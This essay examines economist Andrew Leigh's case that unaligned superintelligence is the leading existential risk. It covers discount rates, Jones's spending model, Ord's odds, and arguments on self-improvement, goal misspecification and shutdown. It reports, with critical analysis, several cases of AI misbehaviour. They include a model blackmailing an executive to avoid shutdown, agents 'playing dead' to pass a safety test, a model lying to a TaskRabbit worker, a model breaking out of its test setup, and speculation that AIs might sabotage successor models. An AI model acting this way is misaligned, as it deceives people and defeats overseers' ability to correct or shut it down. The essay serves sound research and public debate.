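# Andrew Leigh on unaligned artificial intelligence as an existential risk

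## The book, its author and the case for spending on survival

Andrew Leigh is an Australian economist and Labor politician. His book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* (2021) is about the ways humanity could end and the kind of politics that makes them more likely. He worries most about artificial intelligence.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. Leigh often calls this "catastrophic risk". With AI, the worry is superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Such a machine would be unaligned if its goals differed from what people want or value, and it could then do terrible harm without malice.

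Leigh's Parliament of Australia biography, *Hon Dr Andrew Leigh MP*, lists a Harvard doctorate and a chair in economics at the Australian National University from 2004 to 2010. He entered parliament in 2010 and was an opposition frontbencher when the book came out. Since Labor took office in 2022 he has been an assistant minister, now for productivity, competition, charities and Treasury. He has continued to speak about existential risk from AI while in government. In his October 2026 National Press Club speech, *What Should AI Love?*, he said that some architects of the most advanced models now think a rogue superintelligence could end humanity.

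In *What's the worst that could happen?*, an article for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, Leigh recalls marching in anti-nuclear rallies as a teenager and campaigning on climate change as an adult. But when he entered parliament, his priority was people's quality of life, "not the end of life itself". He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that in 2010 he was thinking about climate change but not unchecked AI. Thinking in probabilities changed his mind, helped by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century.

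The book has ten chapters. The first explains why the future matters, and the next four cover pathogens, climate change, nuclear weapons and AI, the subject of chapter 5, "The Last Invention". Chapter 6 sets out the odds. The rest is mostly about populism, which Leigh thinks makes all these dangers worse, and about repairing democracy. In *Meeting the challenge of Global Extinction*, Gareth Evans (2022), a former Australian foreign minister, considered the political chapters the new part of the book. He noted that the odds come from Ord and called them "knowledgeable guesstimates".

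### Columbus and the house fire

Leigh's case for spending public money to reduce small chances of extinction starts with the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists mark down future benefits. At 5 per cent, a benefit *t* years away counts for 1/1.05^*t* of the same benefit today. This makes sense for a road or a dam, since money invested now grows and later generations will probably be richer, but Leigh objects to applying the same rate to lives. Over 500 years the factor is 1.05^500, or about 3.9 × 10^10, so Columbus's life would outweigh about 39 billion lives now, more than the world's entire population. By the same calculation, the life of anyone alive today would outweigh billions of lives 500 years from now.

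The example depends on the rate. At 3 per cent, the bottom of the range Leigh gives for ordinary economic practice, one life from 500 years ago outweighs only about 2.6 million today. That is almost as absurd, and at any positive rate one past life would outweigh eight billion present ones given enough time. Leigh calls the mistake "presentism", a word he borrows from the philosopher William MacAskill, and he told Carroll it was a prejudice on a par with racism and sexism. If future lives count equally, the stakes are enormous. Leigh estimates in his Lowy Institute article that the billion years before the sun engulfs the Earth leave room for another 30 million generations, compared with about 10,000 so far.

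His other argument requires much less. Households insure their homes against fire, even though a fire is unlikely, because the loss would be ruinous and the premium is a small share of income. They do this knowing that the premium exceeds the average loss, so the analogy supports spending more than an expected-value calculation alone would suggest. The analogy is imperfect because insurance pays out after the loss, and extinction would leave nobody to collect. Leigh wants to spend on prevention, which is more like funding a fire brigade than buying insurance. Insurers also have long records (about one house in 300 burns each year, by the book's figure), while no such records exist for human extinction.

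According to the Independent Institute's review of the book, Leigh bases his case for government spending on psychology, arguing that private individuals underestimate both the odds and the size of extreme events, so well-run governments have to make up for it. By 2026 he was putting more weight on incentives.

### A survival term

On 21 May 2026 Leigh gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, under the title "The economics of human extinction". The text, the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), rebuilds the book's case in the language of welfare economics. Society's welfare is

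$$W = E\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,u(c_t)\,S_t\,dt$$

where *c* is consumption, *u* the wellbeing it yields, *ρ* the discount rate and *E* an average over possible futures. The new element is *S*, which equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 ever after. A depression or a war lowers *c* for some years, and then *c* recovers. Extinction switches *S* off for good, and with it everything to the right of that date.

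A simplified case shows how the discount rate matters. Suppose wellbeing stays constant at *u* and the chance of extinction is a steady *h* per year. The integral is then *u*/(*ρ* + *h*), so the hazard acts like an addition to the discount rate. A one-in-six chance of extinction per century is about 0.18 per cent a year. Removing that hazard would raise total welfare by less than 4 per cent if *ρ* is 5 per cent, but would nearly triple it if *ρ* is 0.1 per cent. A case for spending on survival that rests on the far future therefore depends heavily on the discount rate. Leigh keeps *ρ* in the formula and says that the usual rates fit poorly with the survival of future generations, but he does not commit himself to a number.

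The lecture then explains why markets and governments spend too little. The chance of extinction rises with a stock of dangerous capability, *A*, and falls with a stock of defensive capacity, *D*. Building *A* brings profit or strategic advantage, but the benefits of *D* go largely to rivals, to other countries and to people not yet born, who cannot vote, bargain or sue. Each government can also hope that another will pay. Reducing the risk therefore benefits society more than it benefits whoever pays for it, which is the standard economic argument for publicly funding anything from lighthouses to vaccine research.

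### What Jones's numbers assume

Leigh relies on the Stanford economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) for his estimate of how much to spend. Jones leaves future generations out of the calculation. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, a figure economists typically infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

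How much to spend then depends on what the spending achieves. In Jones's model a person splits income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk that strikes, if it does, at the end of a period. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

Here *δ* is the extinction risk, *V* is the value of remaining life measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage fall in the risk from a 1 per cent rise in spending. Jones first uses deliberately cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1 per cent for *δ* and 180 for *V* ($10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000). Their product is 1.8 per cent.

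The full model has a baseline risk of 1 per cent over ten years, half of which spending can remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The results below come from changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
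|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| Some weight on one future generation, equal in number to today's | 29.5 |

Leigh told his audience that "some calibrations" justify spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even giving no weight to future people, and that the baseline selfish calibration gives more than 8 per cent. The second figure is an average, 8.1 per cent, over ten million simulations in which Jones drew the uncertain values at random. "Some" understates the first claim, since spending at least 1 per cent was justified in 65 per cent of the simulations. But in 33 per cent, no spending was justified, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce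 it.

That last possibility is the weakest part of the argument. Decades of research support estimates of the value of a statistical life, but Jones has only a range of assumptions about how safety spending affects extinction risk, from no effect to removing nearly all the risk that money can remove. His model also has one representative agent choosing for everyone, so its result is what a society would spend if it had already solved the free-rider problem that Leigh describes. Jones told Dave Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he could not give the right number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

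Leigh also cites Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, whose figures are higher still. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), they find that a benevolent planner facing odds of doom near 1 per cent would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, to eliminate the risk entirely. No available spending can do that, so the 10 per cent is better read as a measure of how much the danger costs than as a budget.

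### Tiny chances, unborn people and infinite costs

Carroll was sympathetic but objected that people today know very little about what will help the distant future, and that a problem that looks grave now might have an easy fix in ten years. Leigh agreed, but said this is a reason to choose different actions, not to value future people less. That seems right, though it also means that valuing future people equally settles less about policy than the Columbus example suggests.

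Carroll's other worry was about multiplying a tiny risk by billions of people, which is where he finds utilitarian reasoning shakiest. The lecture, for example, cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for every one of the roughly 100 billion who have lived. By that estimate, cutting extinction risk by one part in a trillion trillion would save 100,000 lives in expectation. Almost any project with some account of how it reduces the risk could claim as much, and nobody could check the claim.

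Leigh replied on the podcast by changing the moral basis of the argument. Anyone who loves their children will love their grandchildren, he said, and has no reason to stop at descendants they will never meet. He conceded that this may move childless people less, and it does not change the arithmetic. His better reply is that the chances are not tiny. In the Australian Treasury's *Interview with Ryk Goddard, Hobart Breakfast, ABC Radio* (2026), from the day of the lecture, he said the typical AI researcher puts the chance that superintelligence ends the world at around 5 per cent, and that he would not board a plane with those odds of crashing. If that estimate is anywhere near right, Carroll's problem does not arise. Jones's model helps too, because in it a very small risk does not automatically justify spending. With a risk of 0.1 per cent and the other baseline values unchanged, the best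 level of spending is zero.

Leigh also considers whether unborn people count at all. Following the philosopher Derek Parfit, he contrasts the total view, on which an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, with person-affecting views, on which it can be better only if it is better for somebody. On a strict person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but people who never come to exist lose nothing. Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional lives worth living have no moral value, and points out that citizens talk of being good ancestors and that parents dream about their great-great-grandchildren. This is weak support, since someone can want the people who do come along to flourish without thinking it a loss if fewer come along. Leigh's case for spending on survival doesn't depend on this argument, because Jones's figures give future people no weight. But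 without it he would have to give up the claim that extinction is in a different moral class from the death of eight billion people.

In *Weakness of economics of extinction*, published in July 2026, the columnist Crispin Hull drew a bleaker conclusion from the lecture. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, so a 5 per cent yearly chance of a $100,000 burglary justifies spending up to $5,000 a year (Hull writes $2,000). Hull argues that the loss from extinction is in theory infinite, so the amount worth spending to avoid it is also infinite, and no government will consider that.

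This objection doesn't apply to Jones, because he counts only the loss to people now alive, which is finite, and no one can spend more than their income. It comes closer to applying to Leigh's Columbus example. With no discounting and no end date, the value of the future has no upper limit. The death of the sun sets a limit, but the total is still so large that nearly any expense would pass a cost–benefit test. Leigh's own position is more moderate. In the lecture, he accepts that extinction involves what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put proper probabilities on the outcomes, but he keeps cost–benefit analysis as a disciplined way to reckon with the size of the loss.

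*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises the models' inputs instead. It objects that work such as Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. Jones's 1 per cent is indeed an input, and the case for spending to reduce AI risk depends on having some reason to expect that harm.

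## Why a machine smarter than people might not share their goals

Leigh's argument for expecting harm has four steps: machines will overtake people at almost every intellectual task, they will then improve themselves quickly, their goals may not match ours, and they will resist attempts to switch them off. Some of these steps are much better supported than others. All four predate Leigh. The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, and Leigh's best-known example of mismatched goals comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these worries to a wide audience.

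### Overtaking people

Leigh told Carroll that computers now beat people 99 per cent of the time at chess and 99.99995 per cent of the time at Go. He said a human player has about as much chance as he would have in a boxing match against the world heavyweight champion. The Go figure would mean one human win in two million games. Nobody has played that many, so it is presumably calculated from player ratings.

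Still, the games suggest that machines' progress doesn't slow when they reach the human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that Go programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

Carroll objected that general intelligence is very different from chess or Go. That was a good objection in early 2022, because a Go program could only play Go. Even a year later, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of research on AI and existential risk, described language models as surprisingly general but inconsistent in their reasoning and not much help with practical tasks.

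The objection has become less convincing. Leigh told Carroll that computers would one day be better than people at work such as writing a best-selling book, driving a truck and solving mathematical problems. In the survey he cited, the median date for machines overtaking people was 2061. By late 2026, AI systems were already proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That summer Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman saw little future for the kind of mathematics he liked doing and was very worried that AI could kill everyone.

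Mathematics is well suited to machines because a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. It is no longer plausible that machines can outdo people only at board games, though success in mathematics doesn't amount to superintelligence.

### The last invention

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion". Burden quotes him as writing that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a phrase Leigh used as a chapter title. Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

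Good's argument shows that improvement could continue, but his premises don't determine how fast. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit into two years, until physical limits intervened. If each takes 20 per cent longer than the one before, because the easy gains come first, ten redesigns take 26 years.

Leigh puts it much more strongly in a passage quoted by Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society: "Once a superintelligence can improve itself, it is unstoppable." This assumes that the machine would try to improve itself and that nobody could stop it if it did.

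Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes the first assumption. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the usual reasons for people to fear machines more capable than themselves and argues that a machine would have the same reasons to fear its own successor. (He uses "fear" as shorthand: the system need only act as if it were afraid.)

An AI that makes paperclips might consider building a more capable AI. If it gives the new system a different goal, such as collecting steel, the two will compete for resources. Copying its own goal may not help, because a system that gets credit only for the paperclips it makes itself will compete with its maker. The old AI could tie both systems to a shared measure of success, but the new one might still learn a different goal.

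Researchers call this last problem goal misgeneralisation, and they have seen it happen. In one experiment that Salib describes, they trained an AI in a virtual world to open locked chests with keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. Keys were always scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, though half were now useless. In the same way, a paperclip maker that had learned to value bending metal might build a successor that valued casting it, which would be a failure by the first machine's goals.

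Whether a machine would hold back therefore depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: recognising this danger, improving itself, or making a successor share its goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to be the easiest, because most people can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off once machines reach roughly human ability, at least if the machines can influence it.

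Readers of a shorter version of Salib's argument objected that many upgrades look safe, such as a machine running on faster chips, or making temporary copies of itself and deleting them after a task. Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought they were also less likely to transform what the machine could do. He also thought that even a large increase in speed might change its priorities.

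A bigger weakness is that companies decide whether to build the next model and, as Salib acknowledges, can go ahead whatever the current one would prefer. He suggests that capable AIs might stop them by corrupting data or planting bugs in their code, which is not reassuring. Progress has not levelled off since he first posted the paper in May 2023, when by his account GPT-4 was not very good at machine-learning research. That doesn't refute him, because AIs have had little influence over whether companies build new models.

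Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), disagree with Salib. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the book's website, they argue that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal. Salib agrees that it would help, but doubts that an AI could trust the improved version of itself.

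"Unstoppable" is too strong in any case. A machine trying to get better hardware might need a semiconductor factory, which Salib notes people would have a good chance of noticing. Leigh's claim in the Giblin Lecture is more defensible. He says that whoever is in front might use each generation of AI to design the next, and pull ahead too quickly for outsiders to keep a check on them.

### Getting what you asked for

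Bostrom's example, as Leigh retold it to Carroll, is a supercomputer that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible. It is not hostile to people, but their buildings and cars are good raw material. More appealing goals can go wrong too. A machine told to maximise human happiness might put our brains in vats and feed them drugs. A machine told to cure cancer might give more people cancer so that it could get better at detecting it.

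In perverse instantiation, a machine achieves a goal as literally stated, but in a way that the people who set it would reject. Leigh also calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In the book, he compares putting altruism into a computer with writing a watertight tax code.

Leigh's comparison with tax law is a good one. Clever people with a lot at stake search tax law for outcomes that its drafters didn't intend. Legislators close the loopholes afterwards, and courts can look past the wording to the purpose. With a superintelligence, there might be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards, and no court with power over it.

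Wording the order more precisely doesn't obviously help. Burden describes a machine told to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps counting, and might use the whole planet for the task. Greater intelligence would not necessarily fix this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction and planning, is compatible with any goal. A machine could therefore understand that people hated what it was doing and still carry on.

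Leigh's examples now seem dated. Current chatbots can usually tell what a person means by happiness, and none is single-mindedly devoted to making paperclips. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) accepts that language models don't fit the old picture of machines with arbitrary goals, but warns that they pose risks of their own. An AI can know what people want without being disposed to do it. The keys and chests example is better evidence of this than the brains in vats, because the AI learned the wrong goal from a reward that had worked well in training, not from a badly worded order.

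Leigh gives a more recent example in *Has the Creation of Superintelligent AI Set Us on the Path to Extinction?* (2025), his *Sydney Morning Herald* review of Yudkowsky and Soares. He describes a security test in which OpenAI had a new model try to break into a computer and retrieve a secret code. The programmers had left the target offline by mistake, but the model found an open port on the machine hosting the test, got in and copied the code from there. Leigh comments that no one built a cheater, though one could object that the task itself called for a break-in. Either way, the model reached its goal by a method its makers hadn't thought to block.

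In the Australian Treasury's text of the Giblin Lecture, Leigh raises a difficulty that the paperclip example leaves out. Drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, he notes that a system might be aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. Suppose a smoker asks a machine to order cigarettes. The smoker's past purchases (revealed preferences) agree with the instruction. But on reflection the smoker might prefer to quit (an ideal preference), and quitting would be in their interests. A machine that understood all this would still need some way to decide which of these to serve. Better engineering can't settle that, because people disagree about how far anyone should overrule a person's choices for their own good.

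Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. Engineers understand the training process, but not how the resulting mass of numbers produces behaviour, so they can't choose the system's goals. People would probably be in the way of those goals, much as an ants' nest is in the way of a building site. Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent, which Leigh, in his review, calls well outside the mainstream.

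Not knowing what a machine will want justifies worry, but not near-certainty of disaster. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies the premise that near-certainty depends on, which is that a superintelligence will "almost surely" want something that destroys us as a side effect. A review in Lawfare considers the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Leigh needs a weaker premise, and told Information Age only that we shouldn't assume a superintelligence will have the same goals as humanity. That is easy to accept, and his comparison with fire insurance still works if the chance of a serious mismatch is even a few per cent.

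### The off switch

Carroll asked why people couldn't just unplug such a machine, which he called the dumbest question. Leigh answered that a machine smarter than us would try to improve itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. He said something like this had already happened in the lab, with a program built to maximise its score in Tetris. The game can't be won, because the bricks eventually reach the top. The program played until just before it lost, and then paused the game.

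The story is weak evidence about how a machine would respond to an off switch. The program stopped the game, but nobody was trying to turn the program off, and nothing in the story suggests that it represented its own existence. The program found an unwelcome way to avoid losing, so this is another case of perverse instantiation.

Carroll liked the example but thought it pointed to a distinction between intelligence and the will to survive. He could imagine an AI far better than himself at playing chess and writing symphonies and fiction that had no instinct for self-preservation. In animals, the two go together because evolution produced both. Engineers design machines, so a machine could have one without the other.

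Leigh replied that he couldn't picture an AI that had any substantial desire but didn't care about being turned off. He cited Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which require robots not to injure humans, to obey orders and to protect themselves. Some people think the last law is redundant, because a robot that no longer exists can't follow the other two.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that self-preservation, resources and protection against having one's goals changed are useful for almost any goal. In his lecture, Leigh calls pursuing these things power-seeking and says it requires neither consciousness nor hatred. This reply is better than the Tetris example because it doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

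Burden describes work by Soares and colleagues on whether designers could make a machine content to be switched off. If the machine values shutdown less than continuing to run, it has a reason to resist, but if it values shutdown more, it has a reason to provoke its overseers into switching it off.

Making shutdown worth as much to the machine as carrying out its plan creates a different problem. Suppose a cautious plan is worth 50 to the machine, and so is shutdown. A gamble with even odds of 100 or nothing is also worth 50 on average. But if the machine can shut itself down whenever the gamble goes badly, it gets 100 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 75, so it chooses the gamble over the cautious plan.

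All this applies to a machine that consistently acts to get the highest expected score. Burden points out that people, the most generally intelligent species we know of, don't obviously behave like that, and that it is unclear whether advanced AI would. This was the underlying disagreement between Carroll and Leigh. Leigh is right that a superintelligence will usually have a reason to avoid shutdown if it pursues goals single-mindedly, while Carroll's brilliant but indifferent composer is quite possible if a superintelligence is more like a collection of habits and skills.

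Leigh's 2026 lecture gives a better example than Tetris, a 2025 simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which a model worked as a company's email agent. The model discovered that a senior executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. It threatened to tell the executive's wife and senior colleagues about the affair unless the shutdown was cancelled. According to Leigh, most other leading models, given the same scenario, chose blackmail most of the time without being told to.

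Unlike the Tetris program, these models were responding to a threat of shutdown. But the researchers had invented the scenario, including a guilty secret and a deadline, and a system trained on vast amounts of human writing might simply have continued the story as a thriller would. We can't infer from a high rate of blackmail in one fictional office how often models would blackmail people in a real one.

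The scenario also doesn't settle why they did it. On Leigh's account, survival matters to a machine only as a means to its goal, so it should accept shutdown if a replacement would pursue the same goal at least as well. A model that resisted even then would have something closer to the survival instinct that Carroll wanted designers to leave out, perhaps picked up from the human writing it was trained on. To tell these motives apart, researchers would have to run one test that threatens a model's existence but not its goal, and another that threatens its goal but not its existence.

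Another story in Leigh's review supports Carroll. Some self-replicating AI agents learned to "play dead" during a safety test meant to catch the variants that replicated fastest. The agents that got past the test left more copies, so the behavior spread through natural selection, the process that Carroll said gave animals their will to survive.

Even a machine that tried to stop people from switching it off might fail. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine doesn't need a body if it can get people to act for it. The review mentions an AI system that couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and hired a worker through TaskRabbit to do it, claiming to have a vision impairment. Fooling one worker is much easier than defeating everyone who might switch a system off. But a system becomes harder to switch off as people come to depend on it, and switching it off works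 only if somebody notices the problem in time.

### Whose machine?

In his lecture, Leigh borrows an analogy from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Suppose that in 2027 the world discovered a new country of 50 million geniuses, each able to act ten times as fast as we can. Amodei thinks most national security agencies would probably regard the country as the most serious threat in a century, even if it did nothing hostile.

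A country has its own interests, so the analogy suits a superintelligence that nobody controls. Leigh also worries about a superintelligence that somebody does control. A government or company with sole access to machine intelligence far beyond the human level might gain so large an advantage that rivals, voters and foreign negotiators could no longer restrain it. Economists worry about monopolies because they distort markets, and Leigh thinks this one could be a monopoly on power.

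This danger exists even if the machine has no goals of its own and doesn't resist shutdown. In Gabriel's terms, a system could be perfectly aligned with its owner's instructions and still act against everyone else's interests. Solving alignment in that narrow sense would remove the risk of disobedience but make the machine more useful to anyone who wanted to use it to seize power.

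## How Leigh ranks AI against pandemics, nuclear war and climate change

Leigh told Carroll that he considered unchecked AI the most worrying catastrophic risk, although many politicians still regarded it as science fiction. His ranking of the other risks is less settled. On the podcast he named AI, nuclear war and bioterrorism as his greatest concerns, but in an interview with The Canberra Times before the book's launch he listed pandemics, extreme weather and AI.

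The odds come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his personal estimate of the risk from each danger over the next hundred years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through most of these estimates with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, and Michael Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* covers the rest.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's odds over a century |
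|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human making | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human making | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

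Leigh quotes these figures accurately but describes one too narrowly. He told Carroll that 1 in 30 was the chance of bioterrorism wiping out the world's population, but Ord's figure also covers biological warfare and accidents with pathogens that scientists have made more dangerous.

Evans complained that readers couldn't see how the separate risks combine into one in six. The four he lists (AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change) come to only about 13 per cent. Most of the rest comes from the "other" and "unforeseen" categories. The first includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopia, and the second is for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping them all is the product of the chances of escaping each one, so the total risk is

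$$1 - \left(\tfrac{9}{10}\times\tfrac{29}{30}\times\tfrac{29}{30}\times\tfrac{49}{50}\times 0.999^3\times 0.9999^2\right) \approx 0.18$$

One in six is about 17 per cent, which is close enough for numbers this rough. AI accounts for more than half of it.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the total risk under business as usual would be about one in three. He halved it to one in six because he expects people to respond as the threats become harder to ignore. Leigh uses the one-in-six figure to argue for more effort, but Ord had already counted on some of that effort when he arrived at it.

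In his Lowy Institute article, Leigh compares the situation to playing Russian roulette once a century. The chance of surviving ten rounds is (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe within a millennium is about 84 per cent, which Leigh gives as five in six. This figure assumes that the risk stays the same for ten centuries. Ord doubts that it could, and expects people either to reduce it or to succumb within a handful of centuries. If they cut it to 1 in 100 per century after this one, the chance over the millennium would be 24 per cent, with most of the risk falling in this century.

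### Why AI comes out ahead of the bomb

Leigh explained to Carroll that each estimate is the chance that something happens multiplied by the chance that it would then be catastrophic. For AI, Ord put the chance of building something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50 per cent, and the chance of then losing control of the future at 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives his estimate of 1 in 10.

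A nuclear war, if it happened, would be unlikely to be existential. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said he hadn't rated nuclear war higher partly because there is no known way for a war with current arsenals to cause human extinction. If all-out war had a 10 per cent chance of happening, for instance, and a 1 per cent chance of being existential if it did, the existential risk would be 1 in 1,000. Such a war could kill billions of people and still add very little to Ord's total, provided the survivors eventually recovered. A government therefore can't use his ranking to judge which disaster is likely to kill the most people.

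Natural dangers rank low because humanity has survived them for so long. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 14,000, the odds of lasting that long would have been less than one in a million. They conclude that the true rate is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Even a yearly chance of 1 in 14,000 comes to only 0.7 per cent a century. Leigh used the same reasoning when Carroll raised solar flares. Carroll pointed out that our ancestors had no electrical grid to lose, and Leigh answered that losing it would be bad but wouldn't wipe out humanity.

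That long record provides no evidence about a superintelligence or a designed pathogen, because our ancestors never faced either. In the Australian Treasury text of the Giblin Lecture, Leigh explains why a designed pathogen could be worse than a natural one. In nature, a disease that kills its hosts too quickly has trouble spreading, but a designer need not work within that limit. No known disease combines the lethality of untreated rabies, which is nearly always fatal, with the contagiousness of measles, which typically spreads from one person to 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

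Leigh cites a count of 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019, which killed a total of nine people. He concludes that the terrorists had the will but lacked the ability, and that the ability is getting easier to acquire. Researchers have already rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered for about $100,000.

Leigh also thinks AI is making this easier, since language models spread specialist knowledge and biological design tools help with the engineering. If he is right, the top two risks in Ord's table are not independent. A pandemic that a terrorist designed with an AI's help would count as an engineered pandemic, even though it might not have happened without the AI. Treating the risks separately therefore understates how much of the danger involves AI.

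By 2026 Leigh had narrowed his focus to AI and engineered pandemics. Ord puts these risks at about 10 and 3 per cent, which together make up roughly three-quarters of his 17 per cent total. But his "other" and "unforeseen" categories add up to more than 5 per cent, exceeding his figure for engineered pandemics. Leigh acknowledges in the lecture that some of the gravest dangers may be ones nobody has imagined. Policies for such dangers are hard to write, which is a practical reason to concentrate on known ones.

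### Venus and the secret police

Leigh hesitated most over including climate change. He told Carroll that the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman had persuaded him to include it by putting the odds of 6°C of warming at perhaps 1 in 10 and of 10°C at 1 in 100. Weitzman argued that the most likely outcome may be survivable, but a small chance of something far worse can account for most of the expected damage. Leigh expects 10°C of warming to cause famine and violence and submerge coastal cities.

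He also mentioned Venus, where a runaway greenhouse effect boiled away the water. When Carroll questioned this, Leigh conceded that the probabilities were very low. Ord had looked into the possibility while writing his book and found research concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could do this to the Earth unless the sun were brighter or closer. Ord was less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might add 40°C, but thought it probably couldn't happen either.

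The extreme warming that Weitzman worried about has also become less likely. In his 2024 talk Ord said that emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was now 95 per cent confident that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by less than 5°C. Even at 5°C per doubling, 10°C of warming would take two doublings, or four times the pre-industrial concentration. Wiblin and colleagues report from Ord's book that burning all the accessible fossil fuels could bring 9 to 13°C by 2300, but warming on that scale is further from our current path than it seemed when Leigh was writing. Leigh's case for climate policy would still hold if he took climate change off his list of existential risks, because there are good reasons to cut emissions that have nothing to do with extinction.

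Leigh adds one danger to Ord's list, widespread authoritarianism enabled by surveillance technology. Ord's "other" category already includes dystopia, so he and Leigh differ mainly in emphasis. Leigh did not give Carroll separate odds for it and left the total at about one in six. A tyranny would be existential only if it covered the world and never ended, and the populists who worry Leigh are mostly nationalists with little interest in world government. Such a tyranny is more plausible if one government gains the monopoly on machine intelligence that Leigh described in 2026.

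### Rough numbers

Evans's other complaint was that these numbers are guesses. Leigh had more or less agreed in his conversation with Carroll, calling them "heavily back of the envelope numbers" with huge margins of error. He said they were meant to give the order of magnitude, and that the risk is bigger than people think. Carroll liked this answer, saying that what matters is whether the chance is nearer 1 in 10 or 1 in 100,000.

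Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which Aird thought surprisingly confident for such a subject. Within that range, the risk from AI could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1 to 10 per cent, so pandemics could rank above AI. Nuclear war and climate change, at no more than 0.3 per cent each, would still rank well below both.

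Some critics think Ord is wrong by much more. James Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the size of the estimates matters because Ord's thesis is that we live in a time of uniquely high risk. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists Fodor's figure for unaligned AI as 0.05 per cent over a century, one two-hundredth of Ord's. Fodor considered only one route to disaster and warned readers not to take his number very seriously. If his figure replaced Ord's, the total risk would still be about 9 per cent, but most of it would come from engineered pandemics and the "other" and "unforeseen" categories. Leigh's reply about orders of magnitude would still be right about the total, but not about AI.

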